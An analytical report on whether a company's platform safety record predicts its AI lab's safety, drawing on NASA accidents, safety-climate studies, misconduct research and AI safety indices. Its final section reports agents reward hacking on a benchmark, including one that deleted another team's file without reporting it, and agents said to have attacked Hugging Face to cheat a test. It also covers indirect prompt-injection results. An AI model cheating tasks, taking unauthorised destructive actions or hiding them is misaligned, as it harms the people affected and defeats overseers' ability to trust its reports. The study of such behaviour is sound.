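Diane Vaughan's theory of the normalisation of deviance describes a gradual decline in which nobody has to break a rule or knowingly take a gamble. It comes from *The Challenger Launch Decision*, her 1996 book on the loss of a space shuttle. Engineers notice a part behaving in a way its design does not allow. They investigate, find reasons to think there is still a margin of safety, and record the risk as acceptable. When nothing goes wrong, they expect the behaviour the next time and judge a slightly worse case by the same standard.

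A new lab has no such history, so Vaughan's theory gives little reason to expect a platform's conduct to carry over to it unless the same people run both. The theory also implies that a lab could become less careful with each release that passes without an accident, so good conduct in its first years would be a poor guide to its later conduct.

### NASA's two shuttle accidents

On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals in one of its booster rockets had failed to hold back hot gas on an unusually cold morning. Engineers had first found damage to these seals in 1981, after the shuttle's second flight. The design did not allow for any damage, but the engineers calculated that the seals would still hold, and NASA kept flying the shuttle.

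The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in colder weather than at any earlier launch. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. Nobody at the meeting compared the flights that had seal damage with those that didn't, so they didn't realise how strong the evidence was. All four of the coldest earlier flights had damaged seals, compared with three of the 20 or so warmer ones.

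Seventeen years later, insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing all seven crew members. NASA's design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris, yet foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights with usable pictures. Managers had come to see the damage as something to repair between flights. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers refused.

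The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. Before both the Challenger and Columbia accidents, engineers had to prove that a flight was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove that it was safe. NASA set up a new safety office after Challenger, but the office depended on the shuttle programme for money, as Meyer and Rowan might have predicted. Many of the senior managers were new by 2003, but engineers still had to prove that a flight was unsafe, and 87 successful flights between the two accidents had given managers little reason to question this.

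This is strong evidence that a habit can persist for decades in one programme, but weaker evidence that it can spread to a new one, because the shuttle, its main contractors and the NASA centre responsible for both the boosters and the tank stayed the same. An AI lab inside a social media company is more like a new spacecraft with a new team. The investigators also knew about Challenger when they examined Columbia, so they were likely to notice similarities.

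Debris damaged the space shuttle on its first flight in 1981, so NASA was tolerating both the foam problem and the flawed booster joints before either killed anyone. After Challenger, it redesigned the joints but kept tolerating the foam. Anyone who had asked in 1986 what other departures from the design NASA was accepting could have found the foam problem. Outsiders could usefully ask a company the same question after a scandal, since it may have fixed only the problem that became public.

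### What interrupts carry-over

Safety climate is employees' shared view of how much priority their employer really gives to safety. Psychologists measure it with surveys and find it easier to measure than culture. It can vary a good deal inside one company. Dov Zohar, who introduced the idea in 1980, later surveyed 53 work groups at a single plant. Groups differed in how seriously they thought their supervisors took safety, and those with worse scores had more minor injuries over the following months. The Baker panel saw similar differences between BP's refineries.

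Workers learn a firm's priorities more from their supervisor than from head office, because the supervisor decides many times a week whether safety or the schedule comes first. Content moderators and AI researchers rarely share a supervisor, so any carry-over between the two groups would have to come from people much higher up, who make fewer but larger decisions.

Changes in ownership or senior management can also disrupt a firm's pattern of conduct. In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) suggest that mergers, acquisitions and new senior managers could alter the relationship between a company's safety climate and its accidents, though they did not test this. An acquisition can bring in people with different habits, as Google's purchase of DeepMind did. It can also make either side's earlier record irrelevant to the other, as Twitter's was to Musk after he bought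 it.

### Whether safety climate predicts accidents

Staff surveys of safety climate could give early warning of accidents if a good climate prevents them. But many studies compared a survey with injuries that had already happened, so their results could also reflect how accidents change what staff think of their employer. Beus and colleagues therefore used a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, to estimate separately how well safety climate predicts later injuries and how well injuries predict later safety climate.

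Among work groups and sites, more injuries went with a worse climate afterwards, with a correlation of −0.29. A better climate went with fewer injuries afterwards, with a correlation of −0.24. A correlation of −0.24 means that climate accounts for about 6% of the differences in injuries:

0.24² ≈ 6%

The gap between the two correlations is too small to show that one direction is stronger. The correlations come from only 21 results, and an earlier meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke found the opposite order, with −0.22 for injuries before the survey and −0.33 for injuries after it. The results also varied so much that in some workplaces climate may be unrelated to later injuries. The most reliable predictor among the survey topics was whether employees thought managers were committed to safety, which gives some support to the idea that any carry-over depends on leaders.

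Beus and colleagues found that a survey predicted injuries less well over longer periods after it. Bergman, Payne and colleagues (2014), in *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment*, measured how quickly this happens. They surveyed 7,467 people at 42 sites of one chemical company and compared the answers with incident records from the two years before the survey and the two years after. The table gives the share of the differences between sites that the survey explained, after allowing for other features of each site.

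| Months of incidents counted after the survey | Minor damage or injury | More serious incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 10.8% |
| 3 | 4.3% | 5.3% |
| 6 | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| 12 | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| 24 | 5.4% | 0.9% |

The survey modestly predicted minor incidents for at least two years, and it was useful for predicting more serious ones for about three months. The 10.8% figure may partly reflect chance, because it comes from one month of uncommon events at 42 sites. Even the more serious incidents were not catastrophes.

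These results are discouraging for anyone hoping to predict a rare disaster at a lab from a platform's record. Bergman and colleagues had confidential answers from thousands of employees and were predicting incidents at those employees' own workplaces, whereas an outsider has public information about a different part of the company, often from years earlier. But all 42 sites belonged to one company, so the study could not detect company-wide weaknesses, which are what an outsider comparing Meta with Google is looking for.

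Payne, Véchot and Ashraf (2023), in *Extending the empirical evidence for process safety climate*, come closer to testing whether conduct in one kind of safety carries over to another. They surveyed 748 people in 36 departments of a Middle Eastern oil and gas company about general safety and process safety, taking some of the process safety questions from the Baker panel's survey. Departments that scored well on one usually scored well on the other, with a correlation of 0.73. This could mean that good habits in the two kinds of safety go together, or that employees do not distinguish between them when answering a survey.

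The company's incident records do not support the first explanation and may favour the second. General safety climate was not significantly related to personal or process safety incidents in any of 12 years. Unexpectedly, departments with more process incidents in 2010, 2011 and 2013 had better process safety climates in 2018. Payne and colleagues suggest that managers had made improvements after the incidents.

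That is plausible, but chance is another possibility. Payne and colleagues calculated 48 correlations between climate and yearly incidents, and if there were no real relationships, about two or three of them would still pass the usual test of significance:

48 × 0.05 = 2.4

They found three. The correlations are not independent, so this is only a rough check. With 36 departments, the study could also easily have missed a real but modest effect.

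### What company penalties can reveal

Research on fines and lawsuits covers far more companies. Much of it uses Violation Tracker, a database that the nonprofit Good Jobs First compiles from penalties American regulators have imposed since 2000. According to *Wage Inequality and Labor Rights Violations* (Marinescu, Qiu and Sojourner, 2021), its records come from more than 40 federal, state and local agencies and mainly cover penalties of at least $5,000. Each record gives the company, main offence, agency, date and amount. Good Jobs First also matches subsidiaries of the largest companies to their parents, so researchers can look for patterns across a corporate group.

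A firm is penalised for a violation only if someone reports it or an inspector finds it. Marinescu and colleagues warn that fearful workers may not complain and that enforcement changes from one president to the next. They compared labour penalties with a separate worker survey and found that people in industries with more penalties also reported more abuse and physical danger. Penalties therefore reflect actual working conditions, though imperfectly.

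The violations in the database also differ greatly from failures of content moderation. Leaving hate speech online is mostly legal in the United States, so most of what makes a platform's record good or bad would never lead to a fine. The database can show whether firms that break the law in one area also tend to break it in another, but an outsider must still judge whether lawful neglect follows the same pattern.

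### Wage theft and false accounts

Raghunandan (2021), in *Financial misconduct and employee mistreatment*, asked whether companies that cheat their workers also mislead their investors. The study looked at wage theft, which means denying workers pay or benefits they are legally owed, for example by making them under-report their hours. Raghunandan chose wage theft because the Department of Labor records when each violation began and ended. For most other offences, researchers know only when the authorities caught or punished the company.

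His main sample covers 16,692 firm-years (one company in one year), mostly from large listed companies between 2004 and 2015. In 1,573 of them (9.4%), the company was committing wage theft that the Department of Labor eventually detected. Companies were 13.7% more likely to do so in years when their profits only just met or beat analysts' forecasts. This relative increase adds about 1.3 percentage points to the average rate of 9.4%.

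Executives' personal legal risk also mattered. Between 2008 and 2013, federal appeals courts in different parts of the country disagreed about whether executives were personally liable for wage theft. Wage theft became more common among companies based where the courts had reduced executives' liability, and less common where they had increased it. Culture is unlikely to explain this, because a court ruling changes incentives immediately but changes a workforce's assumptions only slowly.

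Raghunandan counted financial misconduct when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took enforcement action over a company's accounts, or when the company paid to settle a shareholder lawsuit about them. The average rate, counting the current year and the next, was 4.0%. Taking that average as the starting point, as he does, his estimates imply the following:

| Company's situation | Chance of financial misconduct |
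|---|---|
| No wage theft | 4.0% |
| Wage theft, not yet caught | 2.2% |
| Wage theft, in a year when it is caught | 4.3% |

While wage theft goes undetected, it raises profits and gives managers less reason to falsify the accounts. Once the authorities catch it, further wage theft becomes riskier, and companies turn towards financial misconduct. The chance of financial misconduct rises from 2.2% to 4.3%, which is barely above the rate without any wage theft, so most of the increase is a return to the usual rate.

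If misconduct simply carried over from one area to another, a company would misbehave in both at once. Raghunandan found the opposite in the period before misconduct was detected. After detection, the difference from an ordinary company was so small that it would be almost useless for telling companies apart.

His method cannot rule out a lasting culture of misconduct, however, because it compares each company only with itself in other years. It would miss the difference between a company that always cheated and one that never did. He tested for culture separately by looking at companies with other recent violations. These companies were more likely than others to respond to pressure over forecasts with wage theft, but no more likely to switch to financial misconduct. Penalties for environmental, consumer or other workplace offences did not predict financial misconduct either.

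Raghunandan had reached a somewhat different conclusion in an earlier paper, which he summarised in *How Are Non-Financial and Financial Misconduct Related* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. He found that financial misconduct tended to occur in the same year as offences that save money quickly, such as wage theft, but that neither followed the other. He argued that a bad culture would also have linked them across years, and that companies were responding to temporary pressure. In both papers, incentives are the main cause. Their findings differ on whether the two kinds of misconduct occur together or replace each other, perhaps because the later paper separates the year a company is caught from the years before.

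### Restatements and other evidence of a link

A later study of 6,297 companies, covering 48,946 firm-years, found a more lasting connection. It compared regulatory penalties with restatements, which are corrections to accounts a company has already published. It excluded SEC penalties, since those might concern the same faulty accounts. It matched penalized companies with others in the same industry that were similar in profits, debt, age and several other respects.

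A company was 1.5 percentage points more likely to issue a restatement in a year when it was penalized (the average was 8.7%) and 7.5 points more likely to issue one in some later year (the average was 22%). The later increase was about 5 points for workplace safety penalties and about 8 for environmental ones. This is better evidence of carry-over than Raghunandan's results because it links different kinds of offence across different years.

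But it would be of limited use as a forecast. Without the matching and other adjustments, the gap in later restatements shrinks to about 2 points, which follows from the correlation of 0.0127 and the spread of the two variables:

0.0127 × 0.4156 / 0.2530 ≈ 0.021

The adjustments widen the gap because companies with penalties tend to be older and more profitable, and such companies otherwise restate less often. Some restatements correct honest mistakes, and a company that corrects an error may have better controls than one that never finds it.

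Studies of narrower groups of companies have had mixed results. Altamuro and colleagues found that American drug companies that failed inspections by the Food and Drug Administration were more likely to restate their accounts, even though factory workers and accountants do different jobs. Kedia and colleagues found that violations of rules on product safety, competition, worker safety and the environment predicted later financial fraud. Among Taiwanese companies, however, Chang and colleagues found no link between weak controls over operations and restatements.

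*On dimensions of corporate misbehavior* (Horne, 2018) used 187 cases of misconduct against people other than shareholders, such as customers and employees, and found evidence both for and against carry-over. The companies involved were more prone to mislead investors during the same periods, which supports carry-over. But there was also some evidence that they had fewer weaknesses in their financial controls and faced fewer SEC enforcement actions, which suggests that some companies mistreat customers or workers instead of shareholders. Someone looking only at enforcement actions could have concluded that these companies were unusually honest.

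### Size, money and inspectors

Three other explanations could produce a link between offences even if nothing carried over from one part of a company to another. The simplest is size. Suppose that every workplace in the country has a 1% chance of a fine each year, whoever owns it. A company with ten workplaces then has about a 10% chance of at least one fine, and a company with 100 has a 63% chance:

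1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 10%

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

The larger company probably has more complicated accounts too, and so more opportunities for error. It would look worse in both areas even if it were just as careful. Raghunandan adjusted for the number of employees. The restatement study did not list company size among the factors it adjusted for, which is a serious gap. The same problem applies to technology companies. Meta and Google have billions of users, so they attract more scandals than a small platform would, however well they manage their services.

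Financial pressure can also cause offences in several areas at once. A company that is short of money may postpone maintenance, underpay its staff and make its accounts look better than they are. These offences would end when the pressure did, even if they looked like carry-over. xAI's rush to catch up with its rivals is a pressure of this kind, and so is a social network's competition for advertising. If pressure is the cause, an outsider should look at the lab's current finances and market position and pay less attention to its parent's history.

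Raghunandan notes in his summary for the blog that the SEC conducts about 1,000 investigations a year, while the workplace safety regulator, OSHA, might conduct almost 40,000. Safety violations therefore come to light much sooner than false accounts, and can serve as an early warning of them if the two really are linked. But a link can also appear merely because some companies attract more scrutiny from everyone. Raghunandan found that none of the shareholder lawsuits in his sample mentioned a wage case, so one investigation had probably not led directly to the other.

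The difference in how quickly problems are detected is far greater for AI, since users notice a chatbot's sexual images within hours but may never hear about a skipped bioweapons test. A researcher could therefore find that firms with poor trust and safety records have AI labs with more product harms but not more catastrophic-risk failures, only because nobody had detected those failures.

### What happens after a company is caught

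A company's public record consists mostly of what it got caught doing, and getting caught changes its behaviour. Raghunandan found that companies were less likely to commit wage theft in the three years after detection. He and Thomas Ruchti found that companies penalised by OSHA in one state later had fewer violations there and more in other states. A penalty may therefore predict better conduct where it was imposed and worse conduct elsewhere.

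This makes a bad record hard to interpret. A company that regulators have punished for harming teenagers on its social network might have learned to be careful with teenagers everywhere, or it might equally try to recover the lost revenue through a product that regulators are not yet watching. A clean record is no easier to interpret, since the companies Raghunandan studied committed less financial misconduct in the years when they were secretly underpaying their workers.

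This kind of substitution requires two offences that serve the same purpose. Wage theft and false accounts both improve reported profits, so one can replace the other. An addictive feed and a flirtatious chatbot both keep people using a company's products, so they could be substitutes too. Meta's settlement with the states in August 2026 limits how long under-18s can spend on its platforms, and it would make sense to watch whether Meta tries to win that time back with products outside the agreement. Skipping a bioweapons test could save time before a launch, but it would not make up for lost use by teenagers.

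## Comparing companies' platform scores with their AI safety scores

The studies of fines and false accounts covered thousands of companies, but only four companies have published scores for both a large platform and an AI lab. The platform scores come from the RDR Index, which rates technology companies' policies on users' rights, and the lab scores come from the AI Safety Index, in which the Future of Life Institute grades labs twice a year. If conduct carries over, companies with high platform scores should tend to have high lab scores. The AI Safety Index also grades everyday harms separately from preparation for catastrophes, which allows a rough test of whether labs that handle everyday harms well also prepare well for catastrophes.

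### What each index measures

Ranking Digital Rights (2025), the research group behind the RDR Index, checks more than 300 aspects of each company's policies on governance, freedom of expression and privacy. The 2025 edition covers 14 companies and 43 of their services (*Executive Summary*, 2025). Staff at the World Benchmarking Alliance, which hosted the project at the time, did the research with a partner organisation, Open MIC (*Acknowledgments*, 2025). No company scored above 50%.

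The researchers check whether a company explains its rules and publishes figures on enforcing them, but not whether its moderators remove the right posts. Twitter came first in the 2022 edition, with 56%, but Tonneau and colleagues found that it left most hateful tweets online that year.

Even after Musk's cuts, X scored 43% for openness about enforcing its own rules in Ranking Digital Rights' *Data Explorer* (2025), the second-highest score of the 14 companies and slightly above Meta's 40%. The RDR Index is therefore a poor stand-in for a trust and safety record, but it is the only systematic scoring that covers all four companies' platforms in the same way.

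For the AI Safety Index, the seven experts grade each lab in six areas using 37 indicators, which they weight as they see fit. The institute converts the letter grades to numbers, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F, and averages them. The panel includes Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and David Krueger, who initiated a well-known public statement on the risks of AI. Experts worried about these risks may grade strictly, but that would lower every lab's score and need not change the ranking.

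The experts work from public documents and a questionnaire, so they too can give little credit for things a company keeps secret. The five labs that answered the questionnaire took the top five places. Careful labs may be more willing to answer, but answering can also raise a lab's score, because taking part is one of the 37 indicators and a lab that answers can describe safeguards the experts would otherwise not know about.

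### Four companies in both rankings

| Platform owner | RDR Index, 2022 | RDR Index, 2025 | AI lab | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 47 | 49 | Google DeepMind | 2.01 |
| Meta | 46 | 47 | Meta | 1.32 |
| X | 56 | 40 | xAI | 0.65 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 33 | Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 when the order is identical, −1 when one order is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. To calculate it, take the difference between each company's two ranks, square the differences and add them up. For *n* companies without ties, the correlation is:

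1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

In the 2025 RDR Index the order is Alphabet, Meta, X, Alibaba. In the AI Safety Index the last two change places, so X and Alibaba each have a difference of one and the squares add up to two:

1 − 6 × 2 / (4 × 15) = 0.8

That looks like strong agreement, but four companies can line up in only 24 ways. One of these is a perfect match, and three others swap a single neighbouring pair, so four of the 24 orders give a correlation of at least 0.8. If the two scores had nothing to do with each other, a result this good would still turn up one time in six:

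4 / 24 ≈ 17%

The platform scores describe the companies nearly two years before the lab scores do, so the timing suits a forecast. Ranking Digital Rights' *Score changes since 2022* (2025) gives August 2024 as the cut-off for the policies it assessed, and the AI Safety Index uses evidence up to June 2026. The platform scores also predate xAI's purchase of X and Meta's January 2025 changes to moderation.

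However, the result depends heavily on which edition of the RDR Index one uses. In 2022 the order was X, Alphabet, Meta, Alibaba. X's rank then differs by three from xAI's rank among the four labs, and each of the others differs by one:

1 − 6 × (9 + 1 + 1 + 1) / (4 × 15) = −0.2

Twitter had the highest 2022 score of the four companies, at 56%, but Musk's lab, xAI, came last on AI safety. The obvious reason is that Twitter earned its score before Musk bought it, so the later scores are a better guide to xAI. With only four companies, though, one change of owner is enough to turn a strong positive correlation into a weak negative one.

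Microsoft would have been a useful fifth case. It had the highest RDR score in 2025, at 50%, but the AI Safety Index does not cover it.

### Where the two rankings agree best

The RDR order matches the grades exactly in two of the AI Safety Index's six areas, Risk Assessment (which covers testing for dangerous capabilities) and Safety Frameworks. The match is weakest in Current Harms, where the correlation is 0.4.

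If a platform's score reflected how much a company cares about harm to its users, we would expect it to match the lab's Current Harms score more closely than its safety framework score, not less closely. Current Harms is the area closest to trust and safety, since it includes how a lab responds to major incidents and how well it protects users' privacy, while a safety framework deals with weapons and loss of control.

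Disclosure is the most likely explanation. The Safety Frameworks grade depends on a published document, and companies that publish detailed policies for their platforms may also do so for their labs. Part of the Current Harms grade comes from standard tests of the models, which a company cannot do better on by publishing another policy. The two indexes also overlap. A presentation by Ranking Digital Rights (2025) lists whistleblower protection among the things it scores, and the AI Safety Index also grades it. A company with one whistleblowing policy for all its staff may get credit twice, which would make the scores agree a little even if the platform and the lab had nothing else in common.

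With four companies and six areas to compare, these differences could easily be chance.

### Whether the scores move together

Comparing a company with its own past rules out some other explanations for its score, because its size, wealth and home country change slowly. X's score in the Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) index fell by 14.62 points between 2022 and 2025, counting only questions asked in both editions. RDR calls this the largest overall decline in the index's history. X had eliminated its human rights team, published no transparency report in 2022 or 2023, and taken down many of the reports Twitter had published since 2011.

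xAI's score in the AI Safety Index then fell from 1.17 in winter 2025 to 0.65 in summer 2026. Over the same periods Meta improved slightly on both, by 0.9 points in the RDR Index and from 1.10 to 1.32 in the AI Safety Index, where the experts credited its more detailed safety framework. So the company that became much less open about its platform went on to do worse with its lab, and the one that became slightly more open went on to do better.

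The other companies do not fit the pattern. Alibaba made the largest gain of any company in the RDR Index, from 26% to 33%, but its lab received a D− in both editions of the AI Safety Index. Ranking Digital Rights attributes much of Alibaba's gain to China's regulatory crackdown on technology companies and to pressure from international investors. Neither would necessarily have affected how its engineers test a model.

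xAI was one of four labs, out of the eight that the experts had graded before, whose grades fell between winter and summer 2026. The other three, OpenAI and the Chinese labs Z.ai and DeepSeek, have no social network whose decline could explain the drop. The institute had also added two indicators to Current Harms, one on major safety incidents and one on military use. xAI's image scandal broke between the two editions, so the new indicator on incidents probably lowered its grade.

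The timing is also hard to explain. X had stopped publishing its reports by 2023, yet xAI still ranked fourth in winter 2025, two places above Meta. If the same attitude caused both declines, the experts were slow to see it in the lab. Perhaps xAI's faults became visible only when it had more users and more powerful models, or its fall in 2026 may have had separate causes.

X's fall in score also somewhat overstates what happened, because the company published a new transparency report in September 2024, a month too late to count.

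### Labs with and without a platform

Five of the nine labs in the AI Safety Index have no large platform behind them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral, a French company. Their average score is slightly higher than that of the four platform owners:

(2.66 + 2.28 + 0.88 + 0.47 + 0.33) / 5 ≈ 1.32

(2.01 + 1.32 + 0.87 + 0.65) / 4 ≈ 1.21

The gap of 0.11 is far smaller than the differences among the five, which include both the two best labs and the two worst. It also depends on the kind of average used. By median, the platform owners are ahead, with about 1.10 compared with 0.88 for the labs without a platform.

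This comparison tests only one version of carry-over, in which years of moderating a platform teach a company skills that make its AI lab safer. The scores show no sign of this. But labs can also hire people with moderation experience, as OpenAI did with Dave Willner, so companies without a platform may have benefited from that experience too.

The averages cannot show whether a *bad* platform record is a warning. If owners of well-run platforms had better labs than most and owners of badly run ones had worse labs, the two effects would cancel out, and platform owners as a group would look ordinary.

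### Everyday harms and preparation for catastrophes

All nine labs can be used to test whether labs that handle product harms well also tend to prepare for catastrophic risks. In the table, rank 1 is best, and labs with the same grade each receive the average of the ranks they occupy.

| Lab | Current Harms | Rank | Safety Frameworks | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | 1 | B− | 1 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.5 | C+ | 2 |
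| Google DeepMind | C | 2.5 | C | 3 |
| Z.ai | C− | 4.5 | D− | 6.5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | C− | 4.5 | D− | 6.5 |
| Meta | D− | 6.5 | C− | 4 |
| DeepSeek | D− | 6.5 | F | 8.5 |
| xAI | F | 8.5 | D | 5 |
| Mistral | F | 8.5 | F | 8.5 |

The short formula is inexact when companies share a rank, so an ordinary correlation between the two columns of ranks is better. That correlation is about 0.74. If the grades were unrelated, a correlation that high among nine labs would occur only about 1% of the time.

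But this correlation comes almost entirely from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which take the top three places in both columns. Ranking the other six labs without them lowers the correlation to about 0.06. Among those six, how well a lab handles everyday harms barely predicts how good its safety framework is.

Some of that drop would occur with any two related measures, because removing the best performers leaves companies that are more alike and makes the link look weaker. Six labs are also too few to rule out a moderate connection. The calculation does show that the 0.74 mostly reflects a gap between three leading labs and the rest. Those three may be ahead on both measures because they have more money, more experienced staff or more attention from regulators, even if care about one kind of harm doesn't spread to the other.

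Among the six remaining labs, Meta and xAI, which both have social networks, rank higher for their frameworks than for Current Harms. Z.ai and Alibaba rank higher for Current Harms, but neither had published a framework, and the experts wrote that the two companies' ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation. Meta's D− for Current Harms and C− for its framework fit its history of permissive chatbots and improving tests for weapons risks. xAI's framework still received only a D, and its thresholds are not binding.

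Neither column measures exactly what an outsider would want. Current Harms includes military use, which has little to do with how a chatbot responds to a teenager. It also includes whether a lab stops people from removing a model's safeguards by retraining it, which is much harder if people can download the model. The Safety Frameworks grade covers a company's written rules, but the rules its lab follows might be better or worse.

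The same seven people also graded both columns. An expert who admires Anthropic's research may grade its framework more generously, and one who was appalled by Grok's images may judge xAI's framework more harshly. Either reaction would make the two grades more similar. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check how closely the experts agreed or whether some gave each lab similar grades in every area.

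### How the models themselves behave

Testing the models avoids several of these problems, because models can be tested the same way even if their lab publishes nothing. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 17 such tests. One of them, which Gray Swan lists under loss of control, measures reward hacking, which means satisfying a task's scoring system without properly doing the task. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were looking for a way to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

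The test puts AI agents through 25 scenarios, repeated several times, and measures the share of runs in which they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
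|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Grok's result matters because it does not depend on what xAI discloses. xAI's low score in the AI Safety Index could have been partly a penalty for secrecy, but secrecy does not explain why Grok cheated in half its runs. Gray Swan's test also agrees fairly well with the index across labs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds that downloadable models from Z.ai and others did badly, though better than Grok 4.7. Ranked from best to worst by each lab's best reported result, the order is OpenAI,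 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Z.ai, xAI. The AI Safety Index has the same order except that Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI, which gives a correlation of 0.9.

That agreement depends on choosing Google's best model. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often than Grok, and using it to represent Google lowers the correlation to 0.6. It would also rank Google below Grok, even though Alphabet scored higher than X in the 2025 RDR Index. Google's two models differ by 54.8 percentage points, which is more than the gap between Grok 4.7 and the best model in the test.

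Both Gemini models come from the same lab, with the same chief executive and safety framework, so none of those can explain the difference. Flash is Google's name for its faster, cheaper models, and 3.8 is from an older generation than Gemini 4. Google may have trained the newer models differently after seeing how the older ones behaved, or it may put less effort into the cheaper ones. Anthropic's models vary much less, though Claude Opus 5 still cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5.

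A score for a whole company cannot capture differences between its models. Even a perfect measure of Google's attitude to safety would give the same forecast for Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and that forecast would be badly wrong about at least one of them. BP's refineries also differed under the same senior managers, but they were hundreds of miles apart.

Small differences in the table may fall within the margin of error. Gray Swan's range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the model's true cheating rate could be about as low as GPT-6.2 Astra's or as high as Gemini 4 Neon's. The gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 is far too large to be explained this way.

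Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private testing to AI developers. It is developing new tests with Nvidia, yet Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL still had the worst result in Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Attackers had a 94.3% chance of succeeding against it within 15 different attempts.

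Google's models did best in that test, at 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's Claude models close behind. So the lab whose older model cheated most often also makes the models that are hardest to hijack. Resisting attackers and doing tasks honestly are both parts of model risk, but skill at one evidently does not guarantee skill at the other, even among models from the same lab.
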